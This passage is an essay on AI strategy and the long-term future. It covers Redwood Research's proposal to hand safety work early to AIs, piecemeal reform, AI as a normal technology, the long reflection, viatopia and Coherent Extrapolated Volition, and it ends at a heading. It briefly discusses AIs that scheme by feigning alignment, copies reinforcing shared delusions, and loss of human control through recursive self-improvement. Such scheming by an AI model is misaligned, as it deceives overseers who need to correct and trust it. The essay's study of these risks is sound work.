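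The handoff should come early, when AIs are only slightly more capable than they need to be to automate safety research and strategy. Such AIs would roughly match the best human experts, though they might run more than thirty times as fast. Waiting for smarter ones would save little time, because the main delay is the months people need to check the first ones. It would also be more dangerous, because smarter systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing their own aims. Redwood Research worries that developers will instead keep making AI more powerful and put off preparing for a handoff because the idea sounds frightening.

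An AI that doesn't scheme could still fail badly. It has to be good at aligning its successors, judging when to speed up or slow down, and responding to outside threats in time. It also needs sound judgment in fields where nobody finds out for years whether an answer was right. These qualities have to last through the equivalent of decades of work by thousands or hundreds of thousands of copies running at once. The copies must not talk one another into a shared delusion, and if they reflect on their situation, they have to keep endorsing the aims people gave them.

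The first AIs don't have to be perfect, because they can improve the next ones. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". The author is fairly confident that something like it exists, but doesn't know how it works or how hard it is to reach. Staying in it also takes extra effort to keep AIs trustworthy and wise, measured as a percentage of the effort spent on making them capable. If developers need 100 units of computing to reach some level of capability and another 50 to stay in the basin, the extra effort is 50 per cent. It could be close to zero, or ten times the effort spent on capabilities. Needing a lot of extra effort is dangerous when a rival is close behind. The author tentatively guesses that after a good start the AIs would have a better than 90 per cent chance of coping with a lead of about a month.

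This case is weakest for work that nobody can check. Developers can train an AI to write software because they can run the software to see whether it works. They have no such test for an overall strategy for surviving the arrival of superintelligence, or for whether an AI should break a law to make a takeover less likely. Customers will push companies to fix only the failures that customers notice. Experiments can help only partly, because developers would have to infer from small tests how AIs will behave on projects too large to run even once as a trial, and some steps, such as building a smarter AI, are too dangerous to rehearse. Redwood Research mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem and still expects this testing to be hard, and "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months.

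Experts on AI safety disagree deeply about strategy, which suggests that careful people often get it wrong. Redwood Research replies that any of four well-known researchers, including Nate Soares of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, would probably have good enough judgment for the job, even though they disagree a great deal. Poorer judgment within that range might make the work five times slower but wouldn't ruin it. Developers could also combine several styles of reasoning, or test each one by working out what it would have predicted in a controlled case.

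The case for leaving the questions until later is plausible for technical strategy, where experiments can expose many errors. It is less convincing for what a superintelligence should aim for, because an experiment can't show that a society chose the wrong values. Humans would make that choice themselves under Redwood's plan, but they would want advice, and they would find it hardest to tell good advice from bad on this question.

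### Whose adviser?

"Some group of humans" doesn't specify which humans, just as Christiano's definition of alignment doesn't specify who H is. An obedient AI advises whoever owns it. It could teach a chief executive who wants to share power how to do it well, but it would also give one who wants to keep power better advice on keeping it than any ruler has ever had. Better advice helps people get what they already want, and it changes what they want only if they are willing to listen.

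Defenders of deferral argue that anyone who aligns a powerful system and ends the acute risk period without a disaster must be unusually competent and sensible, and so more likely to see why they shouldn't impose their own opinions. They add that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present morals, and that space contains so many resources that nobody needs to fight over a share. They also point out that serious alignment researchers already try to avoid deciding the future for everyone else.

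These answers apply better to researchers than to the people likely to give the orders. Executives, generals and politicians reach their positions through skills other than research, and someone who wants power over other people won't be satisfied with a distant galaxy. Competence is also weaker evidence of good sense if AI does most of the alignment work, as Redwood Research hopes, because the AI's owners could then succeed without much wisdom of their own.

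A better reply is to defer fewer questions. People can leave open what a superintelligence should ultimately aim for and still agree now that no single person may command it. That is a much smaller decision than designing the future, and it would protect the larger decisions. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have proposed a general test for which challenges can wait. Who controls the first systems is a poor question to postpone, because whoever controls them can decide who answers all the others.

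### Solving problems as they come

The piecemeal view doesn't require wise AI advisers, because it involves no final decision for them to help with. The philosopher Karl Popper defended it in a 1940 lecture that leontrolski (2022) reposted in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. In Popper's terms, a piecemeal engineer looks for the greatest and most urgent evils and changes single institutions, such as health insurance or the courts, while a utopian engineer draws a blueprint of the ideal state and then rebuilds society to match it.

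Popper thought that people can agree about suffering much more easily than about perfection. He also argued that rebuilding a whole society requires strong central power, and that the planners have to ignore complaints because the work causes years of hardship. They then miss even the reasonable complaints, which are evidence that the plan is failing. The work takes longer than a lifetime, and if the next rulers have a different ideal, people have made their sacrifices for nothing. In his view, mechanical engineers can design whole machines in advance only because they have already learned from many small mistakes. Nobody has comparable experience of running a society that contains superintelligence.

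The record of large blueprints supports Popper. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, describes how Soviet workers had to make all 1,000 coffins if the plan called for them, even if only 800 people died. Officials judged success by the amount of raw material used, so chandeliers grew heavy enough that they threatened to fall from the ceiling. The consequences were far worse in farming, where the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* attributes some 10 million deaths to collectivization. It also reports that Popper at first took the early Soviet experiments for piecemeal planning, which shows that even he could not always tell piecemeal plans from large blueprints at the time.

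As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Popper also wanted to replace the question of who should rule with the question of how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He valued democracy mainly as a way to remove such rulers without bloodshed. Applied to superintelligence, this means limiting what any owner can do with the system and keeping a way to take it from them. This partly answers the question of who directs the system, and it doesn't require a picture of the ideal society.

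The futurist Kevin Kelly calls a more optimistic version protopia, a future that is always slightly better than the present. An improvement of 1 or 2 per cent a year is too small to notice, but it compounds. At 1 per cent, things become twice as good in about 70 years and about twenty times as good in 300. Kelly expects every solution to bring new problems, and AI to bring the greatest yet. He recommends choosing whatever leaves people with more options.

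MacAskill objects in Forethought's essay on viatopia that superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to rank them. They might speed AI up to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down so they have time to become wiser and better at cooperating, and a rule of fixing the most urgent problem could favor quick gains over the long-term future. Alexander makes a related criticism by picturing every possible set of policies as a point on a landscape, where height measures how well society does. A reformer who only takes small steps uphill will stop on the nearest hilltop, even if a much higher one lies across the valley. Some problems also affect one another. For instance, a rule that AI must obey the law gives little protection if an ambitious government can use the same AI to rewrite the law. Alexander's remedy is to work on such problems as a group without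 rebuilding everything else, which a follower of Popper could accept without giving up much.

### AI as a normal technology

People can solve problems as they come only if the problems come slowly enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that they will in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society without acting as an independent species. They expect people and organizations to adapt more slowly than AI improves, which limits the speed of change. Even if AI discovers a drug overnight, for example, clinical trials still take years. On this view, nobody has to decide all at once what superintelligence is for, because hospitals, courts and legislatures settle that gradually, one use at a time.

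Rapid progress in 2026 has led Narayanan to keep the framework but stress a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity. The main candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. Narayanan takes this possibility seriously, but doesn't think any milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

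In September, Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic on how far AI had automated the company's own work. AI already wrote nearly all the code for many software teams, yet they still needed engineers and released software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects the same elsewhere, with AI taking over any task that people can specify and humans doing the essential work in between that is hard to specify. This slows progress, which Narayanan welcomes because it keeps people in control.

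*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organization in November that will measure progress toward recursive self-improvement and study how to reform institutions. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. That result applies to the agents of mid-2026, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

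Their best-known critics expect the condition to fail. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and come out of it able to do what Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't. But in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, so they mainly disagree about when strong AGI will arrive and what will happen then.

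Recent evidence has strengthened the critics' case. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they would previously have improved in two, and that AI's help with development accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration. So AI is already speeding up the work that produces better AI. The doubled pace could be the start of a runaway loop, but people can still follow it, and it could also level off if the work that humans still do limits further progress.

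### Time and reversible mistakes

Piecemeal repair works if people have time to notice a mistake and can undo it. Popper defended small reforms on the grounds that when one goes wrong, "the damage is not very great" and people can readjust without much difficulty. Kelly says that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding. At an improvement of 1 per cent a year, a disaster that destroyed nine tenths of what people have built would set them back about 230 years. Extinction would be permanent, and a dictatorship with a perfectly loyal machine army might be too, since it could abolish the elections that Popper relied on to remove bad rulers.

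A piecemeal reformer can answer that losing the ability to correct mistakes is the most urgent evil, so piecemeal reform should start by preventing it. Kelly already wants institutions that guard against nuclear war and asteroid strikes. Narayanan makes a similar exception for AI. Fully automated self-improvement is the point where people could lose their collective control over AI, and Narayanan thinks regulation should target it rather than the computing power used in training or superintelligence as such. Narayanan notes that OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely, and that going ahead should depend partly on "informed democratic choices".

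This answer preserves the piecemeal view but requires some planning ahead. Governments would have to agree on the rule before the danger appears, without any earlier failure to learn from, and keep to it while their companies compete. They would also have to define when the loop counts as closed. If a company cuts its points of human review from a hundred to ten, and then to one, no single step looks like the moment when people lost control.

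## The long reflection and viatopia

Piecemeal reformers who accept that some mistakes are permanent need at least one rule in place before the danger arrives. The long reflection is a proposed stage of history based on such a rule. Humanity would first make itself safe, then take as long as it needs to work out what it values, and only afterwards do things it can't undo. MacAskill introduced the idea in 2018, and the philosopher Toby Ord made it central to *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. MacAskill now treats it as one version of the more general idea of viatopia.

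### What people would do and put off

Ord's strategy for humanity, quoted in *What is existential security*, has three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving humanity's potential. MacAskill described much the same sequence in two interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). In his version, extinction risk falls almost to zero, technology is far ahead of today's, and perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is worth doing. He compared this to thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of that time as seven hours is of an 80-year life.

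During this time, people would avoid anything that could fix the course of the future. For MacAskill, that mainly means settling other star systems or committing civilization to one design. Ord's examples, which appear in Overcoming Bias' *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt a wide variety of new biological forms. These examples may conflict with MacAskill's proposal, because he thinks greater intelligence is good on nearly any moral view and pictures people with enhanced minds doing some of the reflecting. If they got those minds through genetic changes, they would already have taken one of the steps that Ord wants people to think about first.

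MacAskill also opposed telling AI to work out what is right and then do it. He called that "quite a reckless thing to do", although he is sympathetic to the idea that there are moral truths. In his view, AI would supply arguments, and perhaps new experiences that bear on moral questions, but people would make the judgments. He allowed that people might hand decisions to AI gradually, over a very long time.

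A lot of ordinary life would continue during the long reflection. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* quotes and criticizes a later book by MacAskill, *What We Owe the Future*. The book favors a variety of cultures and fairly free migration between them, because people's choices about where to live are some evidence of which societies are better. Countries might need international limits on their populations to stop any culture from conquering the rest. MacAskill would also discourage lying and brainwashing, above all by people in political office.

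It is less clear who would take part. MacAskill's figure of 10 billion people suggests that everyone would, and Ord writes of what "we" would do, as if humanity were a single agent. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a set of notes on the idea, asks who this "we" is. Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time had no part. The notes raise the worry that people who enjoy reflection would run the process, decide that those who disagree haven't reflected enough, and lose sympathy for them.

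For Ord, the ultimate aim of the long reflection is a final answer to which future is best for humanity. If moral questions have true answers, people would look for those. Otherwise they would look for the answer that an ideal process of reflection would lead them all to accept. If even that is impossible, they would settle for the best compromise between the remaining views, for instance by dividing the galaxies among them. *Reading List Preview* asks how anyone could know that the process was complete. Ord also has a looser test, under which people should be confident enough about the broad shape of what they want before each bold step. The reflection could then end in stages, with some questions settled centuries before others.

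### From 10,000 years to a few weeks

MacAskill suggested a long reflection of 10,000 years in one of the 2018 interviews and perhaps a million in the other. In 2020, Ord guessed it would take centuries or more. Torges (2026) points out in *How long is the long reflection?* that by 2026 MacAskill was writing that it might not take long in calendar time. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take timescales of weeks or months seriously.

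They have shortened their estimates because of AI. Ten billion people thinking for 10,000 years would do 100 trillion person-years of thinking. A hundred billion AI copies, each thinking a thousand times as fast as a person, would do as much in one year. Stocker considers a more extreme case in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. All the humans who have ever lived have performed roughly 10³⁶ mental operations in total, and a computer the size of a planet could in principle perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all of that thought in a millionth of a second.

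Torges thinks such comparisons mix up two kinds of reflection: learning, where there are facts to find and AI can help enormously, and becoming, in which people change what they value and how they decide. Suppose an AI simulates someone's future in detail and reports that with more reflection they would stop wanting revenge. They still want revenge, because they haven't done the reflecting. A different way of simulating them might give a different result, and there is no neutral way to choose between the two. They could let an AI decide, but they would first have to choose whether it should follow their present values or the values they might come to hold.

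On this view, AI can mentor or coach people, but the change takes place on the timescale of a human life, which is far longer than a few weeks and far shorter than 10,000 years. The argument is weakest for someone who believes in moral truth and already wants to do whatever it requires, since that person could act as soon as an AI found the answer. Torges replies that most people would need to grasp a moral truth for themselves before it moved them, especially if it seemed alien or abhorrent at first.

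### Viatopia

In a January 2026 Forethought essay, MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society that hasn't reached its final form but is "on track for a near-best future", whatever that future turns out to be. People can often recognize a good intermediate stop before they know their destination. A teenager with no career in mind can still see that a good education will help, and lost travelers know to head for higher ground. The long reflection is one proposal for such a stop, though MacAskill no longer wants to assume that the stop must be long.

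*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), a version of the essay with notes, defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A society with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of extinction has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. This condition is much weaker than the near-zero risk that the long reflection requires. If the 40 per cent were instead the chance of an outcome worth −100, as bad as the best outcome is good, the expected value would be only 20 and the society would not qualify. An "outcome" here includes a society's whole history, so people who think a benevolent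 dictator's route to power spoils the result can count that against it.

The definition doesn't tell anyone what to build, so MacAskill borrows an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are the equivalent for a whole society:

- material abundance
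- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A society could have all five and still be heading for a terrible future, so MacAskill adds conditions for good steering. People should keep a wide range of futures open and be both able and motivated to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time, and decisions should let people realize what they value as fully as possible. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn. That last condition conflicts a little with keeping options open, because a structure that is hard to overturn is a mild form of lock-in.

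Viatopia differs from utopia because it doesn't specify a final society, and from piecemeal reform because it gives reformers a direction. Several readers doubted that these differences matter much. One of them, Simon, asked for a case where viatopia and piecemeal reform would recommend different actions, since piecemeal reformers also want health, wealth and peace. MacAskill had objected that piecemeal reformers can't say whether to speed AI up for its cures or slow it down to gain wisdom. But his own list for viatopia includes both abundance and low risk, and doesn't rank them. The formal definition compares options by expected value, which would help only someone who could estimate how each choice changes the chance of a near-best future.

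David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The teenager's education is a fair answer. Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. The omission is serious, even in a list MacAskill calls provisional, because a competent dictator could supply all five primary goods. The steering conditions would exclude most dictators, but only indirectly.

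Some versions of viatopia don't need a pause. MacAskill mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, members are free to leave, and no community can impose its ideal on another. Simon proposed relying on markets, with competition between superintelligences and taxes on the harm they cause. Ord replied that even a perfectly efficient market can leave billions of people in poverty, so a good outcome might depend mostly on redistribution.

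### What a delay would cost

Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion of humanity's potential per year. Over a century that comes to one part in 50 million, and over 10,000 years to one part in 500,000.

People who wait lose that share of resources but may make a better choice about the rest. Let *L* be the share lost, and let the quality of a choice be the percentage of the achievable value that people can expect from it. Waiting breaks even when

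quality of the later choice = quality of the choice now ÷ (1 − *L*)

Suppose that choosing now would secure 50 per cent of the achievable value. The third column of the table shows how good a later choice must be to make up for the galaxies lost by waiting. The fourth adds a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each century of waiting, which people would have avoided by choosing now, perhaps because they would have spread to other stars.

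| Length of wait | Resources lost | Quality needed, no added risk | Quality needed, 1% added risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 50.000001% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 50.0001% | 137% (impossible) |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 50.01% | Impossible |

The galaxies lost during a 10,000-year delay hardly matter, because reflection would only have to raise the quality of the final choice by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point to make up for them. The danger of dying out in the meantime matters far more. Even if reflection could raise the quality of the choice from 50 to 60 per cent, a huge gain, the wait would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 0.18 per cent of extinction risk per century.

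Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If waiting 100 years added that much risk, the later choice would have to reach 60 per cent to break even. This is a strong reason to put existential security first, and to keep the reflection short if security is imperfect.

The calculation assumes that value rises in proportion to resources. The loss from delay is even smaller for someone who would be content with one galaxy. The calculation also assumes that welfare counts the same whenever it occurs. If people discount future welfare by 0.1 per cent a year, the later choice has to be about 10 per cent better to justify waiting a century, and about 22,000 times better to justify waiting 10,000 years. Someone who discounts at that rate should never choose the original long reflection, but would lose almost nothing by waiting a few weeks.

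The calculation also leaves out people who die during the wait. With 10 billion people living 100 years each, about 100 million would die every year, or a trillion over 10,000 years. If welfare is added up across all time, these are ordinary lives that would have ended anyway, but if people already alive have priority, the wait is a terrible loss if going ahead would have let them live much longer. Medicine could remove the conflict by extending lives during the reflection, but Stocker points out that the reflection is supposed to consider whether to extend human life that far.

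### Who would enforce it

The economist Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias in 2021, objects that most irreversible change comes from many small, similar choices rather than a few dramatic decisions. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks an authority that could do this would deserve to be called a "world government".

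He also expects that after centuries in a static world devoted to discussing values, many people would come to see that world as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it. The period might then last forever, which would be a form of the lock-in it was meant to avoid.

Stocker finds the same difficulty at an earlier stage. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and setting up either is the kind of decision people were supposed to leave for the reflection. *Long reflection* concludes more generally that safety constantly trades off against keeping options open, so treating them as separate stages may not make sense.

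Ord anticipated part of this, warning that a world with a single point of control could increase the risk of global totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values. He would prefer only the binding international rules needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defense of the long reflection, Ord never meant it as an exact proposal, and freezing progress for 1,000 years isn't tenable. The essay's main goal is to stop private actors from transforming the universe without a plan. *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* replies that Hanson isn't trying to make the future good by present human values, so he has little reason to like a proposal with that aim. This may explain his tone, but his argument about enforcement doesn't depend on his values.

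A ban only on settling other stars would avoid much of Hanson's objection, because ordinary social change could continue and inspectors would only have to watch launches. It would also protect much less, since a government could still make itself permanent on Earth. A broader ban would prevent that, but it would need the kind of authority Hanson describes. The choice is easier if the reflection is short, because little irreversible change builds up in a few months. If Torges is right that changing one's values takes a lifetime, though, the reflection would last long enough for Hanson's small changes to accumulate.

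### Whether people would reflect well

Even a secure and patient society might reason badly. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that war and commerce have tied people's beliefs to reality, because groups that misunderstood the world lost. Without that pressure, ideas would spread because they are fun to believe, make believers look good, or lead believers to punish doubters. And if the economy stopped growing, one person's gain would be another's loss, so people would use moral arguments to win resources and decide their conclusions in advance. Forbidding lies wouldn't prevent this, since people can avoid awkward thoughts without lying.

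MacAskill relied on migration as a check on bad societies, but it works poorly alongside a population limit, because nobody can show a preference for the most attractive country by moving there if it is full. The critique acknowledges that MacAskill doesn't clearly forbid economic growth, so it attacks a harsh reading of the idea. Its complaint about zero-sum politics is much weaker against viatopia, which has material abundance as a goal. Its worry about how ideas spread still applies, because people can be rich and badly mistaken. The critique proposes reflecting while the economy grows and people settle the galaxy, but anyone who left early with bad values would be very hard to call back.

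Stocker doubts that philosophers can escape the influence of the society that supports them. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it. If people had reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, its philosophers would have a similar motive to decide that those AIs didn't matter.

Wei Dai, whose writing on the subject goes back to 2019, makes a more basic objection in a comment on MacAskill's essay. Better arguments can win only if people can tell which ones are better, and people disagree strongly about that. Dai thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well, and that AI may well make matters worse. People also adopt moral positions to gain status, and rarely admit it. Dai believes that solving these problems would take at least a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy,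 one convincing enough for everyone to accept. Whether real people would come to agree is partly an empirical question, but MacAskill's steering conditions assume much of what Dai thinks is missing.

### Rivals who don't wait

The calculation of delay treats humanity as a single agent, but competing groups face different incentives. If two equal powers each expect half of the reachable universe, each loses one part in 50 million of its share by waiting a century. But a power that leaves first might take the other half as well. Stocker argues that this could make it rational for a self-interested power to break the reflection, and that once everyone knows this, nobody can expect the reflection to last, which makes breaking it even more attractive.

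One reply is that, for most people, making sure AI brings abundance matters much more than getting a larger share of it. MacAskill cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who coined the term "Paretopia" for a future in which everyone gains by cooperating. This reply is convincing for people with ordinary wants, but less so for anyone who thinks that twice as many galaxies would be twice as good. That assumption is also what makes the long-term future look so valuable. A group that holds it could take the galaxies before doing any reflection.

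The wait would also burden the people who live through it. Stocker counts 500 generations in 10,000 years and asks why they would give up new technologies for descendants more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. He accepts that the best counterargument is that AI could finish the reflection in days. But people would have to build that AI first, and they could make the irreversible mistakes while building it.

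### Getting there

Describing a good stopping place doesn't explain how to reach it. The writer Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, makes a related point about relying on later generations to choose well. Gloor argues that if wise and careful people end up in control, we will already have avoided most of the bad futures. The greater danger is that things pass a point of no return by accident and such people never get control.

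In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) tries to identify who would have to agree to viatopia and why they might. AI companies could build tools that help people reflect, and could press governments to make reflection a main use of advanced AI. Governments could offer incentives and negotiate treaties. The public would accept some limits because most people are content once they have enough, and AI could give them far more. Arel is optimistic about the companies partly because many of their leaders signed a set of principles in 2017 that called for planning advanced AI with great care. That is weak evidence of what they would do when close to winning a race, and Arel acknowledges that competition may push them the other way. Arel also notes that a country that adopted viatopia alone could become uncompetitive, so adopting it would require international cooperation.

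A more modest approach, which Arel credits to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, is ongoing reflection. People would keep a good process running and reflect carefully before each major step, rather than take one long pause that ends in a final answer. This avoids Hanson's frozen world and doesn't require anyone to declare moral philosophy finished. It also makes the long reflection similar to piecemeal reform, with the same weakness if the steps come faster than people can think about them.

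MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that a short period of reflection could extend into a longer one. The idea began as a worry that dictators who entrench their power for a short time can use that time to entrench it for longer, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Similarly, countries could, for example, agree not to settle space for five years, and use those years and better AI advice to negotiate a longer agreement. Nobody would have to design 10,000 years of institutions in advance, but whoever held power during the first five years could use the same method to stay in power.

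## Acting on what people would want if they knew more

MacAskill wanted people to do their own moral reasoning, with AI supplying arguments. An older proposal, Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), gives the AI much more of the reasoning. It suggests that a superintelligence should predict what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on whatever they would agree about.

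The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed CEV in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a form of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding its goals instead of a list of goals. This makes the future depend less on the morals of whoever builds the system. Ancient Greeks who programmed their own values into a superintelligence, for example, might have told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. Another indirect approach would tell the AI simply to do what is right. Yudkowsky objects in a later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, that someone would still have to specify what the AI should compute to determine what is right.

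### How the procedure would work

The procedure starts with the wishes of everyone alive, including small children and people who have never heard of AI. Yudkowsky thinks programmers deserve no larger say than anyone else. He leaves out animals and the dead. If living people would include them after reflection, the procedure's result will reflect that, but programmers could build in a mistake by including them from the start.

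The AI then models how each person would think under better conditions. In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A. His "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. The AI makes four changes to its model of each person:

- They know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes finds the simple method that another week's thought would have revealed.
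- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but really he hates Steve and wishes he were free of hatred. A Fred without the hatred would be horrified by the plan.
- They have "grown up farther together", so the AI predicts how people would influence one another as well as what each would decide alone.

These predictions can be unreliable, and Yudkowsky describes three ways to measure this. Spread is how unpredictable a wish is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only until they get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are today.

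The system acts only where many people's idealized wishes agree strongly and few strongly oppose them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The system also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. That would be a fairly good reason to stop anybody from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it.

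The system leaves options open where people's wishes conflict or stay unpredictable. In Arbital's example, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object, but stay out of the choice of pizza toppings, on which people might never agree. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict at all, the system calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

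CEV is also only a starting point, which people's idealized wishes could replace with a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. Before publishing the essay, Yudkowsky began to doubt his rules for weighing agreement, because a system that requires compromise on everything makes the compromise rule itself almost impossible to remove.

### Why it should come second

Yudkowsky later advised against making CEV the first system's goal. According to Arbital, CEV suits only developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a very complicated target. An AI pursuing CEV would act on its own on an open-ended task, and would be harder to make safe than an AI doing a single limited job. Even "know more" is hard to define, so developers would probably need an AI that already understands what they mean before asking it to carry out CEV.

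He recommends first building a limited system to end the immediate danger, much as MIRI planned in 2017. Rival groups could agree in advance to carry out CEV after that. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree to let experiments decide, and people who disagree about ethics might accept CEV in the same way. They will find this easiest before anyone knows what CEV would decide. But whoever controls the limited system will need the others' agreement much less, so the groups would also need a way to hold one another to the deal.

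### Three people and two routes

A lot can depend on how an AI idealizes people, as a simple example shows. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only people alive and must decide what to do with Mars. Ana wants to settle it, Ben wants to leave it wild, and Chloe has no opinion. They could also break the planet up for raw materials, an option none of them has thought about much.

The AI can idealize them by two routes, which present the same facts and experiences in different orders. On route 1, they first study the billions of lives that a settled Mars could support, and then spend a simulated year exploring its deserts, which all three by then see as land for future people. On route 2, they explore first. Ben and Chloe come to love the deserts, and later see the arguments for settlement as a threat.

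| | Route 1: arguments first | Route 2: deserts first |
|---|---|---|
| Settling Mars | All three strongly in favor | Ana in favor, Ben and Chloe strongly against |
| Breaking Mars up | All three strongly against | All three strongly against |
| What the AI does | Settles Mars and prevents its destruction | Prevents its destruction and leaves it unsettled |

Every route leads to a ban on breaking up Mars, but the fate of the deserts depends on which route people take. More information can't show which route is correct, because people end up equally well informed on all of them.

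One remedy is to try both routes and act only where they agree. The AI would then protect Mars from destruction and let the three people argue about settlement. But somebody still has to decide which routes to include. If a third route would make all three people eager to break Mars up, including it would end the agreement on protecting Mars.

### The missing standard

Carlsmith thinks this problem could be widespread. People have a messy mix of desires, habits and intuitions, and idealizing them means making that mix consistent. If they instead had a fixed list of goals, an AI could give them more knowledge without changing the list. On the theory of value behind CEV, the result of idealizing a person defines what is good for that person to pursue, so there is no independent answer to check it against. For example, a novel could contain no false statements and still turn most of its readers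 into egoists. They would say it opened their eyes, while an altruist who hadn't read it would call it brainwashing.

Of the several ways Carlsmith considers to choose a route, the most natural is to give everyone full information. But people could know all the facts and still not know how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition. A mind that could hold all the facts might also be very alien. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. This version's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and he insists that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.

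People could use whichever route they already favor, but they are often as conflicted about that as about everything else. Asking their idealized selves to choose is circular, because almost any route would produce a self that approves of it. For example, someone brainwashed by a machine into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

Yudkowsky's partial answer is to begin the idealization with people as they are and move outward in steps, keeping track of the distance. If their wishes don't cohere, he would let programmers try the steps in another order, provided they look only for coherence and test very few alternatives. In the Mars example, though, this search would favor route 1 on settlement only because it produces agreement, and Ben and Chloe would lose the deserts.

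A different reply is that the routes may agree often enough. Carlsmith accepts that almost none of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks, so he can call that a mistake even if they disagree about much else. He would treat them as advisers and keep the final choice for himself. Betting on agreement is still risky for people who already have firm convictions. Someone devoted to ending cruelty could lose that commitment by following a route that nobody had a good reason to pick. Some people overlook this risk when they argue that the bet risks nothing because no answer is better than another if the routes diverge.

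In a 2026 online discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, one commenter suggested a version of CEV that tries to avoid alien results. The AI would predict what a person's distant future self would do to help the present person, rather than adopt the future self's values, and would act only where many simulated paths give the same answer. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* similarly suggests that a principled method could average different extrapolations or find where they overlap.

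This is a good answer to the galaxy-sized brain, which could keep its mirrors and still recommend the puppies. It also gives up some of the moral growth that CEV was supposed to allow, because a future self who serves an ancient Greek's present values might help arrange the glorious death. The commenter would also let people talk with their future selves first, so they could change their minds. But then the order of the conversations could matter, as it did on Mars.

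### Whose wishes count

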